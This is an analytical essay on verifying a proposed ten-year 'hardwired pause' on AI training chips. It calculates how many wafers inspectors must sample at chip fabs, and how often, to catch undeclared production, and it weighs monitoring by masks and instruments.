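In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" in AI development. For about ten years, fabs would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Because the fabs would keep running, inspectors would have to find undeclared training chips among tens of thousands of lawful wafers. The treaty would have to set how many wafers they test and how often they visit.

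### What the proposals ask of chip factories

Two co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan to Nautilus. Holliday explained that training a model requires certain operations that an inference-only chip restricts, and that manufacturers could also set the chips to run only models that had passed safety standards. Fithian argued that the plan could be enforced mainly because of the supply chain. One Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the patterns on the most advanced chips, and one German company makes their mirrors. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips.

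Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three members of the group, adds that "Chip fabrication would have to be strictly monitored", but does not explain how. Its proposal relies heavily on controls on training-capable chips, lithography machines and rare earths.

Other proposals also treat the fab as a convenient place to check. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), monitoring new production is feasible because a few fabs make virtually all high-end AI chips, and it looks considerably easier than tracing chips already sold. Monitoring would become much harder if production spread to more places or if AI chips could be made without huge factories, though the paper considers the second possibility speculative.

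The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, has published a more detailed scheme called Plan A. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the plan has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short online summary, gives the target as tracking 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites". The chance of finding the remaining 1.5% cannot be inferred from this target.

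The closest existing government check on fabs is a check on paperwork. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes an American rule under which fabs can no longer judge a design's performance from the specifications their customer provides. Designers have to prove that their chips comply with export controls, even for the decade-old 16- and 14-nanometre generations. A treaty could demand similar proof for every lot, but the American rule relies on the fab to check its customers, and under a treaty the fab itself might be cheating. A treaty that covered these older generations would also require inspectors to visit many more fabs.

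None of this tells a drafter how many visits to write into a treaty, so the numbers have to come from the detection formulas.

### A violation that continues

If an undeclared run continues throughout the treaty and testing an undeclared wafer always exposes it (r = 1), the chance of detection at a given hidden share depends only on the total number of wafers tested, however many visits they came from. With a hidden share of 1%, inspectors need to test 230 wafers for a 90% chance of detection, 299 for 95% and 459 for 99%. Smaller hidden shares require proportionally more wafers. The table divides the 95% totals among quarterly visits.

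| Hidden share (f) | Total wafers | Per visit, over one year | Per visit, over five years | Per visit, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 75 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 | 150 | 75 |

Sampling only eight wafers per quarter would be a poor basis for a treaty. Each visit would have a 7.7% chance of finding the run, so an operator who started just after a visit could expect to go undiscovered for more than three years. The 95% chance of detection also applies only to a run that begins on the first day. If the operator starts three years before the treaty expires, inspectors have a 62% chance of finding the run in the 12 remaining visits.

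The drafters should therefore decide how soon they need to find a violation and divide the 299 wafers among the visits within that period. For a deadline of one year, the schedule at f = 1% is:

| Visits per year | Wafers per visit for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 2 | 115 | 150 | 230 |
| 4 | 58 | 75 | 115 |
| 12 | 20 | 25 | 39 |

With 75 wafers per quarterly visit, the expected detection time falls to just under six months.

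Gan's model gives one reason to want a short deadline. Gan considers two countries that have both paused and calculates how long one would have to respond if the other secretly resumed. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the main example, so a secret advance takes less time the longer the pause has lasted. The response time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. Both countries can justify the agreement only while the response time exceeds 6.89 months, which it does for the first 18.9 months. Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, and the payoffs that set the 6.89-month limit are also assumptions.

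A ban on training chips would slow progress toward a secret training run, because the stock of chips available for one would stop growing. That delay would depend on fab inspections, since undeclared chip production would make the stock grow again. If the parties wanted a 95% chance of detecting, within six months, undeclared production that made up 1% of a fab's wafers, inspectors would have to test 150 wafers at each of two quarterly visits or 50 at each of six monthly visits.

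### Spreading the sample over lots

These figures assume that every tested wafer comes from a different lot, because wafers in the same lot are alike and a perfect test needs only one of them. An inspector who tests 75 wafers from 75 lots has a 53% chance of finding a 1% run. Testing five wafers from each of 15 lots would reduce that chance to 14%, and testing three complete lots would reduce it to 3%.

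When the test can fail, a second wafer from the same lot is worth something, since it gives a second chance of recognising the same undeclared product. Whether to take it depends on costs. If finding and opening a box costs L and testing a wafer costs W, two wafers per lot give better value than one when

L / W > r / (1 − r)

If a test has a 50% chance of detecting a banned chip on a wafer, inspectors should take a second wafer from a box only if reaching the box costs more than a test. If the chance is 90%, reaching the box must cost more than nine times as much as a test to justify a second wafer. Both results assume that tests miss banned chips by chance, not because the chips are disguised.

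Sampling by lot also shrinks the population. Among the 3,200 to 4,000 lots in a fab the size of TSMC's Fab 20, a hidden share of 0.1% is only three or four lots. If four lots in 4,000 are undeclared, one visit needs to test about 2,100 lots for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 2,995 in the simple formula. The difference is small at f = 1%, where 40 of the 4,000 lots are undeclared and the number of lots to test falls only from 299 to 288.

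### A campaign of 13 weeks

If the operator instead makes undeclared chips only once, and those wafers are in the building for 13 weeks, inspectors must test all 299 wafers within those weeks. With evenly spaced visits, a quarterly schedule allows only one visit in that time, so inspectors must test all 299 then. A monthly schedule allows three, so 100 wafers per visit are enough.

| Visits per year | Visits during the campaign | Wafers per visit for 90% | For 95% | For 99% | Wafers per year at 95% |
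|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 1,196 |
| 12 | 3 | 77 | 100 | 153 | 1,200 |
| 26 | 6 | 39 | 50 | 77 | 1,300 |
| 52 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 36 | 1,196 |

Inspectors don't know when the campaign will happen, so they have to test at this rate throughout the treaty, or about 1,200 wafers a year. That is nearly 40 times the 32 a year that would eventually expose a run lasting the whole decade. Visiting more often doesn't reduce the total. With two visits a year, half of all possible campaigns would fall between visits, and inspectors would miss them however many wafers they tested.

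Unpredictable visits require inspectors to sample more wafers. If inspectors draw 12 dates at random over the year, the formula for time-limited violations requires 215 wafers per visit instead of 100, because some campaigns will meet only one or two visits. Scheduling one visit on a random day in each calendar month requires fewer. An operator who watches for visits would do best to start a campaign just after a visit that came early in its month, but would still face a visit in each of the next two months. Sampling 150 wafers at each of those two visits gives a 95% chance of detection, so this schedule adds 50 wafers per visit.

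The same arrangement fails with quarterly visits. If inspectors come in the first days of a quarter, the operator has the rest of that quarter free of inspections and can expect to finish most of a 13-week campaign before the next visit. Catching campaigns of this length with unannounced visits requires roughly one visit a month.

### How many chips a run would have to make

The significance of a hidden share of 1% depends on how many chips it amounts to. Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips. According to the Mint article, going significantly beyond such models requires hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

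A large AI chip occupies about 800 square millimetres, and roughly 60 such dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If 60% of the dies work, each wafer yields 36 chips, so 100,000 chips require about 2,800 wafers, or 111 lots. In a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month, a run using 1% of that output produces 7,200 chips a month and reaches 100,000 in 14 months. A run using 0.1% would need more than 11 years, longer than the ten-year ban. One 13-week campaign at 1% produces about 21,600 chips.

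These figures lead to a simpler rule for the sample. Suppose the operator needs U undeclared wafers in total. How fast it makes them hardly matters, as in the earlier fab example, so the expected number of undeclared wafers in the inspectors' samples is U multiplied by the share of the fab's output that they test. A 95% chance of detection requires that expected number to be about three. Inspectors should therefore test a share of output equal to

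3 / U

For U = 2,800, this means sampling about one wafer in 930, or about 260 a year at a fab producing 20,000 wafers a month and 320 at one producing 25,000. Quarterly visits that sample 65 to 80 wafers each would be enough if the run lasts long enough to overlap at least one visit.

Choosing the larger programme of 1,200 wafers a year therefore means deciding that runs as small as 600 wafers matter. Whether 21,600 extra chips matter depends on how many training-capable chips the operator's state already has. According to the Mint article, states might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of existing chips. A government that had kept 80,000 chips out of the census could reach Astra's scale with just one such run.

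The article acknowledges that hiding a violation could become easier as algorithms grow more efficient. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run halved every two years, a run that took 100,000 chips at the start of the treaty would take about 3,100 at the end. Those would fit on 87 wafers, fewer than four lots, and inspectors would have to test one wafer in 29, or some 8,300 a year. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point below which training runs are too small to control. For fab sampling, that point in wafers is 3 divided by the share of output inspectors test, so a fixed testing programme would become less adequate as the number of chips needed fell. The drafters could require a review every two years that increases the sample if dangerous training runs need fewer chips.

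An operator with several fabs could divide the run among them. This doesn't help the operator if inspectors take the same sample at every fab, because they are about as likely to catch an operator with a hidden share of 0.2% at each of five fabs as one with 1% at a single fab. But inspectors have to take the full sample at every fab, since they don't know in advance which one the operator will use.

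### Lots that move faster than the rest

The calculation so far assumes that undeclared wafers take as long to make as lawful ones. A fab can rush selected lots by putting them at the front of every queue. An operator would have good reason to rush the undeclared wafers, because they would then spend less time in the building and make up a smaller share of the wafers an inspector could pick.

Suppose undeclared wafers are 1% of a fab's output, and lawful wafers take 120 days to make. If the undeclared wafers also take 120 days, they are 1% of the wafers inside the fab at any moment. If they take 15 days, the time Rapidus promises for its hot lots, only about an eighth as many are inside.

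| Time in the fab for undeclared lots | Share of wafers inside | Total wafers for 95% | Per quarterly visit, over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.0% | 299 | 75 |
| 50 days | 0.42% | 714 | 179 |
| 15 days | 0.13% | 2,375 | 594 |

If an operator can rush a wafer lot eight times as fast, inspectors must therefore test about eight times as many wafers, and under the 3/U rule the share of output they must test rises by the same factor.

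Inspectors can remove most of this advantage by treating priority lots as a separate group. A fab can rush only a small fraction of its work, since each rushed lot delays others, and its scheduling software must mark which lots go first. If priority lots are 5% of output and take 15 days, only 20 to 25 of them are in the building at once. Inspectors could test one wafer from each, which would expose any undeclared lot among them, and use the rest of the sample on ordinary lots. The operator could omit the priority mark from the records shown to inspectors, but the lot's wafers would then be much further along than their recorded start date implies, which would reveal the omission.

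Inspectors could also sample finished wafers, because undeclared wafers make up 1% of what leaves the line regardless of how quickly they went through it. If the fab kept its finished wafers for three days, inspectors would find about 80 to 100 lots, enough to sample 75 wafers, each from a different lot. A three-day store works for a run that continues for years. Short campaigns would require a much larger store, because a given lot would be in a three-day store for only a tenth of the days between monthly visits.

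An operator could also rush a campaign between two monthly visits. But to start and finish 2,800 wafers within a month, the operator would have to start them all in about two weeks, using more than a quarter of the fab's capacity during those two weeks. The drop in lawful output would be hard to explain. Smaller batches every month would avoid that problem, but each would have to escape detection at an unannounced visit.

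### How easily a test recognises a training chip

Every number so far assumes r = 1. With a weaker test, the totals grow in proportion to 1/r.

| Sensitivity (r) | Total wafers for 95%, f = 1% | Per quarterly visit, over one year | Per monthly visit, 13-week campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 75 | 100 |
| 50% | 598 | 150 | 200 |
| 20% | 1,497 | 375 | 499 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 749 | 999 |

At 10%, inspectors visiting monthly would have to open at least a quarter of the boxes in the fab on every visit. If the test cannot detect wafers the operator has disguised, r is zero and no sample is large enough.

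The sensitivity depends partly on which chips the treaty allows. The hardwired pause permits at least two kinds: general inference chips that restrict the operations needed for training, and chips with a single approved model built into their circuits. *Hardwired*, an article in a technology newsletter, describes an existing chip of the second kind, the HC1, made by a startup called Taalas. It permanently encodes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model in an 815-square-millimetre die that TSMC makes with its 6-nanometre process. The HC1 uses no high-bandwidth memory, and its transistors hold the model's weights, which removes most of the usual traffic between memory and processor.

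An inspector with a microscope should be able to tell a model-specific chip from a general processor, because the arrays that store the weights take the place of circuits that a training chip needs. A restricted general chip would be much harder to judge, because it could share most of its layout with a training-capable version and might differ only in a small block of logic or a setting that the manufacturer fixes at the end. A treaty that allowed only model-specific chips would therefore give inspectors a higher r, so they could use a smaller sample, but it would be less attractive to industry. The Mint article says that rapid turnover of frontier models limits the appeal of model-specific chips, but predicts that a pause would make them more attractive.

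Sensitivity also depends on how far along its route a wafer is. Suppose an inspector can recognise a training chip only in the second half of its route. A sample drawn from the whole line then has r = 50% and needs 598 wafers, while a sample drawn only from lots past the halfway point has r = 100% and needs 299. However, sampling only later lots means that each undeclared lot can be recognised for 60 days instead of 120, which covers one or two monthly visits instead of three or four. This is acceptable when inspectors are looking for a continuing run, but for a short campaign they would do better to take part of the sample from earlier lots.

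Until the parties have measured r in trials at a cooperating fab, they should assume a low value when they set the sample. Starting at r = 50% and halving the sample after successful trials would be safer for the treaty than starting at 100% and having to ask for more wafers later.

### What the inspections would cost the fab

A workable schedule for a large fab might be one visit on a random day each month, with inspectors sampling 150 wafers from different lots and checking every priority lot. For r = 1, this gives at least a 95% chance of catching a 13-week campaign that fills 1% of the fab. It gives the same chance of catching a continuing 0.1% campaign within 20 months, by which time the campaign would have produced about 14,000 chips. A 0.1% campaign lasting only 13 weeks would probably escape detection, but it would produce only about 2,200 chips.

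The 1,800 wafers a year are 0.6% to 0.75% of the output of a fab that makes 20,000 to 25,000 a month, and the fab would lose that share if the examination destroyed every one. The loss would be smaller if inspectors only cut out a few dies or photographed the surface, though a wafer taken out of its clean box for an ordinary microscope might be unusable anyway.

Inspector time is probably a bigger constraint. If each wafer takes an hour on an instrument, two instruments running day and night need just over three days for 150 wafers. Monthly four-day visits by a team of four take 192 inspector-days a year for each fab, not counting travel.

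False alarms also increase with the sample size. Inspectors would test 18,000 wafers at one fab over ten years, so to expect no more than one false alarm, they would need a test that wrongly flags at most one in 18,000 lawful wafers. Under the eight-wafer schedule, a rate of one in 320 would be enough. Inspectors could probably meet the stricter rate only by confirming each alarm with a second, different test.

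### Watching continuously instead

Instruments or resident inspectors could replace some of these visits. Under the monthly schedule, inspectors are on site 48 days a year. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock would take three shifts a day, or 1,095 a year, nearly six times the effort of monthly visits. Automatic instruments would need far less labour once installed.

Under continuous monitoring, unlike sampling, every lot passes the monitor. If 1% of the output of a fab making 20,000 wafers a month is undeclared, eight undeclared lots pass the monitor each month, or 24 in 13 weeks. If the monitor has an independent 12% chance of recognising each one, its chance of catching at least one in that time is 1 − 0.88^24, or 95%. Such a monitor would match a perfect laboratory test on 100 wafers a month, and would also leave no gap between visits for a rushed campaign.

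That calculation assumes independence, but all 24 lots would carry the same design under the same false label, so an instrument that accepted the first would probably accept the rest. Sampling by hand has the same problem, but inspectors can bring a new method on their next visit, while an operator can study a fixed instrument for years. The monitor would also check 9,600 to 12,000 lawful lots a year, so even one false alarm per 10,000 lots would send inspectors to the fab about once a year.

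Inspectors may do better to watch masks than wafers. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and the lithography machine copies that pattern onto every wafer. An undeclared run of 2,800 wafers needs its own masks, and the operator would use the same ones for the whole run. Inspectors could register each mask when it entered the building, examine it once in detail, and put a camera or a seal on the store. A fab has far fewer sets of masks than lots, so they could check every set instead of a sample. The operator would then have to smuggle masks in or switch them between inspection and use, and a counter on each lithography machine could make switching harder. The machines are difficult to hide. According to the Mint article, one ships in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

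Customers would probably object to this even more than to stored wafers, because a mask is easier to copy from. In Gan's calculation, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which both countries can justify the agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. That cost covers only resources. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, but leaves this threat out of the model. For a fab, secrets lost through a cheap camera might well cost more than the inspectors' salaries.

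Nuclear inspectors use both approaches. As Baker describes, they regularly check each state's accounts on site and keep facilities under surveillance. A fab regime could do the same. Instruments would reduce the unmonitored time between visits, and inspectors would use visits to confirm that nobody had tampered with the instruments and that the wafers matched their labels.

The instruments wouldn't be ready on the first day. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* puts the development of the plan's verification technology at one to two years, and equipment for fabs might take as long. A treaty that began with monthly visits could cut the sample once the parties trusted the monitors. In the first two years, inspectors would have to test the full 3,600 wafers at each fab, and if an examination took an hour, they would need to hire and train examiners before the ban began.
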